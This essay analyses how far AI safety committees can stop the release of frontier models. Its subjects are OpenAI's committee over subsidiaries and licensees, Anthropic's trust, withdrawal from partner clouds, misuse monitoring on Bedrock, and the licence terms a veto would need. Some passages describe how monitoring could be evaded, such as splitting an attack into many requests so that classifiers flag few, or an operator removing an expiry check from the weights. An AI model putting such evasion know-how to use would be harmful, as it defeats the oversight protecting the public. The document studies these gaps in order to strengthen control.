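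The suit names both the Foundation and the Group as defendants and relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Not having signed the memorandum therefore does not protect the Group. The state could in principle use the same laws against a subsidiary or partner that endangered the public, whatever authority the SSC had over it.

### Two subsidiaries, a joint venture and a licensee

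Suppose OpenAI Group has shared a model's weights with four other companies when the SSC finds that the model can break into well-protected networks. The committee halts the release, but all four companies want to launch.

| Company | Is it a controlled affiliate? | What the committee can do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary that the Group owns entirely | Yes | Halt the release, with the Group enforcing the decision | The approval right literally covers only the Group's actions |
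| Subsidiary in which the Group owns 60 percent | Almost certainly | Halt the release, with the Group using its majority | The subsidiary's directors also have duties to the other owners |
| Joint venture that the Group owns equally with another firm | Probably not | Tell the Group how to vote | The other owner can disagree |
| Licensee that owns 27 percent of the Group | No | Restrict what the Group supplies | The licensee already has the weights |

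OpenAI already operates through more companies than the Foundation and the Group. The lawyer who signed the California memorandum for the nonprofit did so as deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC. If a wholly owned subsidiary released the model, the Group would have a weak excuse in saying that it had done nothing itself. The Group chooses the subsidiary's directors and can replace them, so letting the launch go ahead would be the Group's decision. Delaware's courts generally expect the directors of a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary to run it for its parent's benefit, so the directors could follow the Group's order to stop the launch without much legal risk.

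The directors of the 60 percent subsidiary would be in a more awkward position, because they owe duties to the company and all its shareholders, including the outsiders who own the other 40 percent. If the halted model was most of the subsidiary's business, the outsiders might sue, particularly if the Group kept selling its own competing model. The directors could reply that a cyberattack would also have ruined the company, which would be persuasive if the SSC had shown them its evidence. The rule that only the mission counts would not protect them, because it applies only to the Group's directors. The Group could avoid most of this trouble if the other owners agreed at the outset that the subsidiary would follow the committee's decisions.

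OpenAI would not ordinarily control an equal joint venture, because neither owner can outvote the other, though a casting vote or the right to appoint the chief executive might change that. The SSC could still tell the Group to vote against a model's launch. That vote would block the launch if the founding agreement requires both owners to approve each new model, but not if the venture's managers can launch a model unless both owners tell them to stop. OpenAI's negotiators could settle which rule applies with a sentence in the agreement, but adding one is much harder after the owners have fallen out.

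The licensee resembles Microsoft in October 2025. Microsoft's shares in OpenAI Group give the Foundation no power over Microsoft, so Microsoft cannot be one of the Foundation's controlled affiliates. The shares do give Microsoft some influence over the Group. Not For Private Gain reports that the Group's shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12-month period.

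The Foundation held 26 percent, Microsoft 27 percent and other shareholders 47 percent. If votes followed shareholdings, the other shareholders would have needed Microsoft's support to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. Microsoft has no vote on the SSC and could not choose the replacement, since only the Foundation appoints directors. But a director who wanted to withhold a lucrative model might reasonably worry about Microsoft's reaction.

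OpenAI could also lose control of a subsidiary that already has a model. Suppose the Group owns 60 of the subsidiary's 100 shares, and the subsidiary raises money by issuing 25 new shares to an outside investor. The Group would then own 60 of 125 shares, or 48 percent, without selling any. Unless the Group kept special rights, the subsidiary might no longer be a controlled affiliate, but it would still have the weights.

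The memorandum requires OpenAI to notify the attorney general before the nonprofit consents to a change of control of the Group, but it has no equivalent rule for the Group's subsidiaries. The SSC could argue that issuing the shares was an action relating to safety and security, because it moved a dangerous model beyond the committee's authority. That argument ought to succeed, but whether it does depends on the unpublished contract.

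### Why the committee sits above the Group

The SSC serves the Foundation's board, so its authority can extend to the Foundation, the Group and any company the Group controls. A committee of the Group's board would have authority over the Group and its subsidiaries at most. If the Foundation created a second company alongside the Group and moved research there, the committee would have no authority over that research. A committee inside a subsidiary would be weaker still, because it might stop its own company from selling a model in France while the Group sold the same model everywhere else.

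A company's board can ordinarily dissolve its own committees or change their members. Because the SSC belongs to the Foundation, the Group's directors cannot do that as Group directors when they dislike a decision, but all of them also sit on the Foundation's board. Within a year of the restructuring, the attorneys general required OpenAI to have a second director, besides Kolter, who served only the nonprofit. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not named one.

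A drawback of the committee's position is that it is further from the people who build and release models. As chair, Kolter can attend meetings of the Group's board and its committees, and he receives everything the Group's directors regularly receive, along with any other safety information they get. The memorandum does not give him similar access to the boards of subsidiaries or joint ventures. If a subsidiary planned a launch and nobody told the Group's directors, the SSC might not hear about it either.

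Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the Group, and the SSC's members are part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the Group is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The campaign thought this showed a worrying view of the nonprofit's role. Taylor had been asked about safety research staff, so his answer is weak evidence of how he regards the SSC, but it does suggest that the committee gets most of its facts from employees of the company it is supposed to check.

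OpenAI could correct this without a new agreement. The memorandum already provides for the Group to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research and model access it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could therefore ask for a few engineers to track every company that holds an unreleased model.

### Whether signing a licence needs the committee's approval

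Signing a licence is clearly an action of OpenAI Group when the Group is the signatory, but it is harder to say whether the licence relates to "safety and security".

A licence that includes the weights can determine who runs a model, which safeguards they must use, and whether OpenAI can withdraw it. It also puts copies on more computers, which may make the weights easier to steal. If managers could sign such a licence without involving the SSC, they could promise a partner every model for the next six years, and the committee could object only after the partner had acquired its rights. The committee could gradually lose much of its power this way, even if it kept its formal authority to halt releases.

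OpenAI could answer that the approval right concerns safety "as described above", and that the earlier text of paragraph 9 concerns "processes and practices". A contract that fixes a price and a term of years is not a process or a practice. The reference to previous practice may also help OpenAI, because if the SSC did not review licences before October 2025, managers could argue that the restructuring did not give it the power to do so. They could also object that a part-time committee cannot approve every customer contract that has some bearing on safety.

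Managers could also cite paragraph 7 of the California memorandum, which lists actions for which the Group needs the nonprofit's written approval. The list includes "any sale of material assets" of the Group and its subsidiaries, taken together, but not licences, so the drafters may have deliberately left licences to management. The omission is only weak evidence about what the committee can refuse, because most of the list protects the nonprofit's rights as a shareholder, such as its Class N shares and its power over the board, and the SSC's approval right has a different purpose.

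A licence might still be so broad that it amounted to a sale. Both the Foundation and the Group are incorporated in Delaware, whose law has long distinguished major disposals from ordinary business. Under section 271 of the state's General Corporation Law, a company needs its shareholders' approval to sell, lease or exchange all or substantially all of its assets.

In *Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger International* (2004), the Delaware Court of Chancery considered when a sale covers "substantially all" of a company's assets and so requires a shareholder vote. Hollinger International, a newspaper publisher, had agreed to sell the group that published London's *Daily Telegraph*. Its controlling shareholder, a company through which Conrad Black held his interest, argued that shareholders had to vote on the sale. The court disagreed. It interpreted "substantially all" to mean essentially everything,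 and although the Telegraph group was extremely valuable, Hollinger International would still have a substantial and profitable business after selling it.

Hollinger International had also argued that section 271 did not apply because subsidiaries owned the Telegraph. The judge was sceptical, since a company could then avoid a vote by holding its assets through subsidiaries, but he did not have to decide the point. Delaware's legislature addressed it in 2005 with a new subsection that counts a subsidiary's assets as its parent's if the parent wholly owns and controls the subsidiary.

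Paragraph 7 is more protective than section 271 because it covers a sale of "material" assets, which can be much less than substantially all of them, and does not limit "subsidiaries" to wholly owned ones. If a 60 percent subsidiary sold an important model outright, the Group might therefore need the nonprofit's approval, even though the subsidiary's assets would not count under section 271.

A licence like Microsoft's is harder to fit under either rule, because OpenAI still owns the models and can license them to others. An exclusive licence to everything OpenAI owned would look much more like a sale. Paragraph 7 also covers a "Deemed Liquidation Event", which venture-backed companies often define to include an exclusive licence of substantially all their assets. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, so that term would not ordinarily help the nonprofit either.

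The SSC's approval right is best read as covering the parts of a licence that affect safety. The committee could refuse a term that let a partner receive weights before a review, or insist on one that suspended the licence if the committee halted the model. Managers would still decide the price. Ordinary contracts with customers who use a model on OpenAI's own servers would not need separate approval, because OpenAI could stop serving those customers if the committee objected. This reading would let the committee protect its veto without making it responsible for the whole business.

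It is unclear whether OpenAI follows this reading. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose whether the SSC had reviewed its Pentagon contract and had any input into it. The same question applies to the April 2026 amendment to Microsoft's licence, which OpenAI agreed to about six months after the restructuring, when the approval right should have been in force.

The committee might also have conflicting incentives when deciding whether to refuse a valuable deal. The Foundation will receive more shares if the Group's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the SSC's decisions about releasing models. The same incentive would apply to a licence worth billions of dollars.

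If the Group signed a licence without the SSC's required approval, it would breach its contract with the Foundation, but the partner would probably keep the licence. The law generally protects an outsider who reasonably believes that a company's officers have authority to sign. A partner that knew approval was necessary could not rely on this protection. Microsoft almost certainly knows about the approval right, since the memorandum is public, but it could argue that it had no reason to think the right covered licences because the memorandum does not mention them. OpenAI makes that argument easier by keeping the contract secret. If the contract does require the committee's approval for licences, publishing it would put future licensees on notice.

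### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, power over who sits on its board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which trustees hold special Class T shares that let them elect a gradually increasing number of directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned stock market listing, the directors whom the Trust can elect and remove will make up a majority of the board.

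This power differs from the SSC's authority to halt a particular model. Trustees who thought a release was dangerous could try to persuade the directors or replace some of them. The new directors could then stop the release at Anthropic and, through its control of its subsidiaries, at those companies too. The Trust's influence, like the SSC's, starts at the top of the group and can reach just as far down, but it would usually take longer to have an effect.

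Anthropic's directors must also consider more than OpenAI's when they decide a safety question. They must balance shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of people the company affects and its public benefit purpose. A majority chosen by the Trust might still put safety first, but the duty Anthropic describes in the filing does not require them to ignore profit.

After the listing, a company the founders own will hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. If he is right about that, trustees might be slow to intervene over one model even if they had the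 votes.

The Trust has no more authority over a cloud company than the SSC has over Microsoft. Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, which limits their influence over Anthropic but gives Anthropic no influence over them. Anthropic now depends on them for revenue and computing power. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, the three cloud companies accounted for 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. For computing power, Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon alone.

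Trustees who wanted Claude removed from Amazon's platform would have to persuade a majority of Anthropic's directors. The directors would have to accept lost sales and a dispute with a major supplier. Anthropic's managers could then do only what its contract with Amazon and its control of the computers allowed.

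## Who can withdraw a model that a cloud company runs

Anthropic has to ask Amazon to switch Claude off on Amazon's Bedrock service. In June 2026 Amazon announced the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 the same day the US government ordered restrictions on it. In August OpenAI announced that it would cut off Cursor, a coding tool that relied on its models, but by December OpenAI had dropped the plan. The company that runs a model can stop it, but these cases suggest that whether the company does so depends largely on legal pressure and commercial interests.

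### How a cloud company runs another company's model

AWS runs each model on Bedrock in accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer cannot read Bedrock's logs or what customers type. AWS keeps a separate account for each region, so it may have to switch off several copies to withdraw a model. Fable 5 first went on sale in Northern Virginia and Stockholm, according to AWS, so there were probably at least two copies.

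When a customer's program sends a prompt to Bedrock, the service first compares the customer's data settings with the model's requirements. If the model's developer requires AWS to keep a record and the customer has forbidden it, Bedrock returns an error. Otherwise the prompt goes to the model, and classifiers check for misuse. The customer gets an answer, and AWS may keep a copy of the exchange.

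This process doesn't require the developer to act at the time, so the developer has no obvious way to interrupt it. AWS can disable the model for everyone, and can suspend a single customer who breaks the rules or ignores questions about suspected misuse.

AWS sells Claude through a second route, the Claude Platform on AWS, which it describes as "Anthropic's native platform experience". That suggests Anthropic runs more of this service itself. If so, Anthropic might be able to shut down Fable 5 there on its own but need Amazon's help to shut it down on the other route.

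On Microsoft's platform, Foundry, Microsoft would have to disable an OpenAI model, whereas Anthropic apparently hosts Claude itself and could stop it alone. Anthropic listed Google's cloud, along with AWS and Foundry, as a place where it would re-enable Fable 5, so it evidently can influence access there. But this does not show whose computers hold the weights, because the effect on customers would be the same whether Anthropic changed access itself or asked Google to do it.

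### Who watches for misuse

A committee may approve a powerful model partly because someone will monitor how people use it. On Bedrock, the monitoring arrangements changed twice between June and October 2026.

In early June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a fully automated system in which classifiers sorted prompts and answers by type of harm. AWS could share the resulting statistics with developers, but it did not store the text, and no person read it.

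Fable 5 arrived on 9 June with a different rule. Customers had to let Bedrock send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have staff read them. AWS said the purpose was to find patterns of misuse that a single exchange would not reveal.

Many businesses had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed inside Amazon's systems. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, who argued that the data-sharing rule turned Bedrock into Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". A German user called the rule a deal breaker, and a healthcare customer asked whether it would need a separate privacy agreement with Anthropic. Farris also complained that AWS had publicised the new model much more than the setting that lets a company forbid data sharing across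 all its accounts.

These objections probably explain why the rule changed again. By October, according to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon staff carried out the human review that Anthropic required, and Bedrock no longer sent customers' text to any developer. Old settings that permitted sharing still worked, but they only allowed AWS to do the review.

The October rules also differ by model. The table below omits suspected child sexual abuse material, which AWS handles separately for every model.

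| Model on Bedrock | What AWS keeps to detect misuse | Who examines it | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Automated systems and, in some cases, AWS staff | Customers in a special programme until the end of 2026, and others whom Anthropic exempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody | Everyone |
| Most OpenAI models | Exchanges that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days | Automated systems | Eligible customers who ask AWS |
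| OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights are public | Nothing under the rule for other OpenAI models | Nobody under that rule | Everyone |

It is unclear how much AWS staff can read, because two AWS documents differ. The October version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for human review of Fable 5 exchanges that a classifier has flagged, while AWS's guide to data retention allows staff to review any request.

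Suppose a committee approves a model because reviewers can look back over a month of a customer's activity. An attacker then splits a break-in into 40 requests, and the classifier flags two of them. Under the rule for Fable 5, AWS would have all 40 requests and might recognise the plan. Under the rule for most OpenAI models, it would have only the two flagged requests, which might well look like a false alarm. If the attacker was using an exempt customer's account, AWS would have none. The model would be the same in each case, but the committee's reason for approving it would hold only in the first.

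An exempt customer such as a bank that AWS has dealt with for years is a less likely attacker than an anonymous subscriber, and it may have strong legal reasons to keep its records private. The classifiers that block dangerous requests as they arrive can also work without a stored record. But if someone stole the bank's password, nobody at AWS could reconstruct what the thief had asked for.

AWS lets Anthropic decide which Claude customers are exempt, and for other models it decides each case with the developer. OpenAI would therefore have some influence over exemptions, even though it cannot read the traffic. Its Safety and Security Committee could ask it for a list of exempt Bedrock customers, or insist that nobody be exempt for a model the committee considered especially dangerous.

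Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model", and AWS (2026) explains that such models carry extra conditions on data retention, safety review and access wherever they are offered. These conditions can vary considerably. Members of a special programme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, for example, are exempt from data retention until the end of 2026. After that, AWS is to keep their records for up to 30 days, and it plans to let them hold the encryption keys and choose where to store the data. Depending on how AWS builds the system, a customer with the key might be able to make the records unreadable when an investigator needs them.

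A committee that approved Fable 5 in June on the understanding that Anthropic's staff would look for misuse would have been relying on Amazon's staff by October. Amazon's reviewers may be as diligent as Anthropic's, and they may respond faster because they can suspend the customer themselves. But the committee would need to know about the change to judge whether its approval still made sense.

### The suspension of Fable 5

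The government's order of 12 June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Because Anthropic could not check nationality, it had little choice but to suspend both models for everyone.

Anthropic could not carry out the whole suspension itself. InfoQ reports that on 12 June AWS added a note to its launch announcement saying Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access to the two models. Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models stayed available. So the government gave the order, Anthropic decided how widely to apply it, and Amazon removed the models from Bedrock.

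The models seem to have disappeared from the other clouds at the same time. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Anthropic's statement, listed Anthropic's own service, Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry among the affected platforms. It is a weak source for the timing on each cloud. But the order applied to foreign nationals on any platform, so leaving the models on sale through Google would have defeated its purpose.

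The suspension also affected companies less directly connected to Anthropic. Vercel runs AI Gateway, which lets programmers reach many developers' models through one connection. Vercel told users in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know whether or when the model would return. The gateway passes requests to whoever hosts the model, so it can't offer the model once the host refuses them.

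Customers could struggle to tell where they were using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to identify every direct and indirect connection to it, including any in sales software or coding tools that foreign employees used. The law firm also suggested checking whether a supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model. Those requests would have failed if every host had refused them, but a host that had missed the order or blocked only some accounts might still have answered them.

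The models returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to re-enable it on the three partner clouds as quickly as possible. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reported on 4 July that work to restore it on the partner clouds was still under way.

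The repair may explain some of the delay. Anthropic left the model unchanged and trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had found. A cloud company that hosted its own copy would have had to install the classifier before reopening access. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. A reseller whose customers were annoyed by this would have a commercial reason to prefer the old classifier.

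AWS presumably kept its copy of the weights throughout, since it expected to need them again. Revoking access is much easier to reverse than deleting a model, which is useful if the alarm is false. But the developer still depends on the partner while the suspension lasts.

The episode is good evidence that a developer can get a model off partner clouds quickly, but much weaker evidence of what would happen after a safety veto. AWS could have broken the law itself by continuing to serve foreign users, and Amazon had reported the fault. Fable 5 was only three days old, so few businesses could have depended on it. If OpenAI's committee wanted to withdraw a model that had been on Azure for a year, Microsoft would face no government order and would have many more customers relying on the model.

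### The threat to cut off Cursor

Cursor's customers could use models from several developers, including OpenAI, to write software. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in shares, and completed the purchase in August. SpaceX already owned Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which competes with OpenAI.

On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. It also wrote that the capabilities of its coming Astra model gave OpenAI "a new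 level of accountability" for how customers used the model.

OpenAI's contract let it cancel within a limited period after Cursor changed hands. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, for the sake of the programmers who used its models in Cursor. It would not supply Cursor with new models during those 76 days.

The cut-off would have stopped Cursor from selling OpenAI's models. However, IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) pointed out that programmers could still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys, the codes that identify a customer who deals with OpenAI directly. That might have been acceptable if OpenAI mainly objected to SpaceX as a customer, but a committee worried about the model itself would have had to block that access too.

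OpenAI did not carry out its plan to cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended that access without setting another deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that the tool would offer the GPT-6 family, including Astra, and that the deal strengthened the protections on how people use the models and their outputs. The companies have not disclosed the details of those protections.

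Clubic, relaying TechCrunch, speculates that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX might hope to rent data centres to OpenAI. OpenAI may also have got the assurances it wanted, in which case the threat worked. Without seeing the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether SpaceX gave up anything important.

This case shows how a safety veto might work differently for new and old models. OpenAI could refuse to supply Astra from the day it gave notice. Ending access to models that programmers already used was slower, and OpenAI eventually decided against it. However, OpenAI was responding to a customer it distrusted. If it had discovered that a model was dangerous, it might have acted far faster, depending on what its contracts allowed.

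### How far a withdrawal can reach

A developer can withdraw a model most completely when it runs every copy itself. It can refuse all requests, including those that arrive through a reseller or a gateway, and nobody else has the weights to restart the model. But the developer cannot recall what the model has already produced. A programmer keeps the code the model wrote, and a competitor that has trained its own model on the first model's answers keeps what its model learned.

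A copy on a partner's cloud is the next easiest to withdraw. The partner can switch it off as quickly as the developer could, but the partner has to agree, and it still has the weights afterwards. The developer can find out whether the model is still on sale, but would find it much harder to check whether the partner's own engineers were still using it.

These differences concern what is technically possible, and they do not match what happened in the 2026 cases. Fable 5 left Bedrock, where Amazon ran it, on the day of the order. OpenAI's models stayed in Cursor, although OpenAI could probably have refused Cursor's requests at any time.

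Isolated installations are harder to reach than either. A military network or a laboratory that handles secret data may have no internet connection, and the customer or a contractor runs the model on site. The developer cannot stop the model remotely or see how people use it, so someone has to ask the operator to stop it. If such a site had been running Fable 5, Anthropic's new classifier would have had to arrive on a disk or other physical medium.

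A developer could prepare for this by giving the installation a permission that expires. Suppose the software stops unless the operator loads a new code every 30 days. If the committee refuses to renew the permission, the model keeps running for at most 30 days, and for 15 on average if the refusal is equally likely to come on any day. A shorter period would give the committee more control but create more work for the operator. An army would also be reluctant to depend on software that could stop during an operation.

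An expiry check in ordinary software would not stop a determined operator for long, because an engineer with the weights could remove the check or run the model with different software. Encrypting the weights and keeping the key inside tamper-resistant chips would be stronger protection, but the developer would still have to trust that the chips worked and that nobody had made an unprotected copy.

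Isolation has some safety benefits. Few people can use the model, the operator usually knows who they are, and the lack of an internet connection would make it harder for the model to attack outside systems. A committee might reasonably accept an isolated copy of a model that it would not allow on a public website. But isolation would be a poor safeguard if the main danger came from the operator, because nobody outside the site would be able to notice misuse.

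No one can fully withdraw a model once its weights are published. OpenAI can ask websites to stop offering its gpt-oss models, and Amazon can remove them from Bedrock, but anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep using it. AWS's lighter rule for these models therefore makes sense. If AWS kept records of suspicious use, a customer with something to hide could avoid them by running the same model on its own computers.

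Withdrawing a private model can also achieve less if a public model has the same abilities. When Anthropic tested the technique that led to Fable 5's suspension, it found that Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws and produce the same demonstration of an attack. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi K2 line, has generally published its models' weights. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the fault, but if its result is correct, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers.

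A committee that approves the publication of a model's weights therefore has to complete its judgement before release. It also has to test the model without its safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters and train the model to stop refusing requests.

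## What a partner would have to agree to for a veto to bind it

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI Group to stop selling a model, but it can stop Microsoft only through Microsoft's contract. A developer that wanted its safety committee's decisions to bind a partner would need seven terms in the partner's contract. Most are ordinary in software licensing, and developers already publish versions of several. The unusual one would make the partner's right to a model depend on the committee, and no developer is known to have signed such a term.

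### The seven terms

The most important term would define which models the licence covers. A licence to "all models the developer trains before 2033" gives the partner a right to each model as soon as its training ends. If the licence instead covers "models the committee has cleared in writing", the partner has no right to launch a model until the committee clears it, even if the committee is slow to decide. The clearance should name the version of the model, the platforms and the safeguards, because the same weights can be much more dangerous with a weaker filter.

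Clearance does not cover dangers that researchers discover later, so the partner would also have to agree to suspend the model when the developer notifies it of a halt. The companies would need to agree who can send the notice, how many hours the partner has to comply, and whether it must also stop its own engineers from using the model. They would also need a rule for disagreements, because the committee could do little more than object if the partner were allowed to keep running the model until an arbitrator decided.

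A limit on changes would stop the partner from fine-tuning the weights, removing a classifier or connecting the model to new tools without fresh clearance. A total ban on changes would make many licences almost useless, since partners often adapt models to their products. A more workable limit might let the partner fine-tune on ordinary business data, provided it reran an agreed set of safety tests and stopped if the results got much worse.

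The developer can't enforce any of this unless it knows what the partner is doing. Monitoring would give it regular information, such as reports of misuse and a list of customers with lighter safeguards. An audit would let someone inspect the partner's records and computers to check those reports. The partner would probably accept an outside auditor who told OpenAI only about breaches more readily than OpenAI's own staff, because the partner's customers may not want OpenAI to see their data.

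Flow-down terms matter when a model passes through several companies. Suppose OpenAI licenses a model to Microsoft, Microsoft sublicenses it to a software company, and the software company installs it at a hospital. OpenAI has a contract only with Microsoft. If the software company has not agreed to suspend the model on request, Microsoft could switch off its own copy while the hospital's copy kept running. A flow-down term would require Microsoft to put the duty to suspend into its contract with the software company, which would have to do the same with the hospital. OpenAI would also want the right to enforce the duty against the software company directly, because Microsoft might be reluctant to sue its own customer.

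The developer would also need a say over changes in the partner's ownership, because otherwise a company the committee distrusted could obtain the weights by buying the partner. Finally, the partner would have to return or delete the weights when the licence ended or a halt became permanent. Nobody can prove that a secret copy does not exist, so the developer would want the partner to keep few copies from the start and record where each one was.

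### What companies already publish

Anthropic's *commercial terms* require customers and their users to follow its Usage Policy when using its services. ConductAtlas' *anthropic api usage policy*, an outside summary, describes that policy as covering people who reach Claude through a cloud company and forbidding weapons development. Anthropic's terms for US agencies that buy through a reseller apply the same policy to the agencies and their users.

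These flow-down terms deal with how customers behave, but a safety committee may halt a model that every customer is using properly. According to the copy of Anthropic's suspension clause in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, Anthropic can suspend a customer if there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services", if the customer breaks the rules on use, or if the law forbids the service. If a committee found that Claude could break into other people's networks, that would be a risk from the service more than a risk to it, so Anthropic would have to read the clause broadly or rely on a different term.

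Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement*, for companies that promote Claude and help customers use it, is stricter. A partner is liable for everything its affiliates do under the agreement, and an affiliate's breach counts as the partner's own. Anthropic can suspend or terminate the agreement immediately if a partner breaches the Usage Policy in a way that creates a safety risk. When the agreement ends, the partner must return or destroy the materials Anthropic gave it. But joining the programme does not entitle a company to resell or sublicense Claude, so the agreement is more useful as a source of wording than as a precedent for binding a partner that holds the model's weights.

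| Term | Closest public example | How it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| No right to a model before clearance | None known | |
| Duty to suspend on notice | Anthropic can suspend a member of its partner programme over a dangerous breach | It depends on the member's conduct, whatever a committee thinks of the model |
| Limits on changes and on removing safeguards | Anthropic's Usage Policy restricts what customers do with Claude | Customers use a service and do not hold the weights |
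| Monitoring and audit | AWS keeps exchanges with Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days to look for misuse | The developer has no known right to inspect AWS's computers |
| Same duties for sublicensees | Anthropic's Usage Policy applies to customers' own users | It governs use, not what happens after a halt |
| Consent to a change of ownership | OpenAI could cancel its contract with Cursor for a limited period after SpaceX bought the company | OpenAI could leave but could not block the sale |
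| Return or deletion | Anthropic's programme members must return or destroy materials | The materials do not include weights |

Published audit rights are also limited. Anthropic's *k12 terms*, for schools, require a customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity and its use of the service. That would help Anthropic investigate a suspicious account, but it is much less than a right to inspect the machines a partner runs a model on.

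Cloud companies' terms for other developers' models are somewhat encouraging. AWS has already attached a developer's safety requirements to one model, through its data rules for Fable 5. Older terms from Anthropic (2024) for Claude on Google's Vertex platform required customers to comply with Google's policies as well, and stated that Anthropic was not responsible for Vertex. Customers therefore had duties to both companies, but the terms did not set out Google's duties to Anthropic.

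The contracts that would settle this are mostly private. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed for its stock market listing. They include financing agreements with Amazon and Google, an equipment lease and two office leases, but none is a contract for selling Claude on another company's cloud. Anthropic also redacted large parts of the commercial agreements it did file. Its resale contracts could contain several of the seven terms or none of them.

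### Conditions and promises

The wording of these terms affects what a developer can do when a partner breaks them. US law distinguishes a condition, which limits what a licence permits, from a covenant, which is a separate promise. A licensee that breaks a covenant is liable for breach of contract, but one that ignores a condition may be using the work without permission, which may infringe copyright.

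In the leading case, *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), Robert Jacobsen managed a project that gave away software for programming the chips in model trains. Its licence let anyone copy and change the files "provided that" they marked their changes and met other requirements. A competitor, Katzer, allegedly used some of the files in its own product without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of the changes. According to Stanford CIS (2008), a research centre on internet law, the trial judge thought the licence "intentionally broad" and saw at most a breach of contract. He refused to order Katzer to stop while the case continued.

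The appeal court disagreed. Extracts in Google's *Contract and Copyright Remedies Available under Open Source Licenses* show that it held that "provided that" ordinarily creates a condition under California law, so anyone who distributed the files without meeting the requirements was acting outside the licence. The court added that restrictions like these might be meaningless without an injunction, because nobody could calculate the damages. A developer would have the same difficulty proving what it had lost if a partner launched a halted model.

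*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) limits this approach. MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft. Blizzard's terms forbade such programs, and Blizzard argued that players who used Glider infringed its copyright and that MDY was liable for helping them. The appeal court rejected that argument because nothing in the section on bots made a player's licence depend on obeying it, and under Delaware law, which governed the terms, courts prefer to read an ambiguous term as a covenant rather than a condition of the licence. The court did uphold a separate claim against MDY over Glider's evasion of Blizzard's detection software.

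The court also required a connection between the broken term and a right that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or distribution. Its example was a licence to make one copy of a book, on the understanding that the licensee will not read the last ten pages. A licensee who makes a hundred copies infringes copyright, while one who makes a single copy and reads to the end has only broken a contract.

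Some of the seven terms could pass this test. Running a model involves copying its weights onto servers and into memory, so a licence could permit that copying only while the committee's clearance is in force. Fine-tuning arguably produces an adapted version of the model, which a copyright owner can also forbid. A duty to send monthly reports on misuse is more like the ban on bots, because a partner that fails to send one has not copied anything.

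Microsoft could still argue that a clearance condition goes too far, because the court in *MDY* did not want software owners to turn any conduct they disliked into infringement just because running a program copies it. OpenAI could reply that Blizzard's players already had permission to run the game, whereas clearance would determine whether Microsoft had permission to run the model. OpenAI's argument seems better, provided that the licence puts the condition in the same sentence as the permission rather than in a later section on safety.

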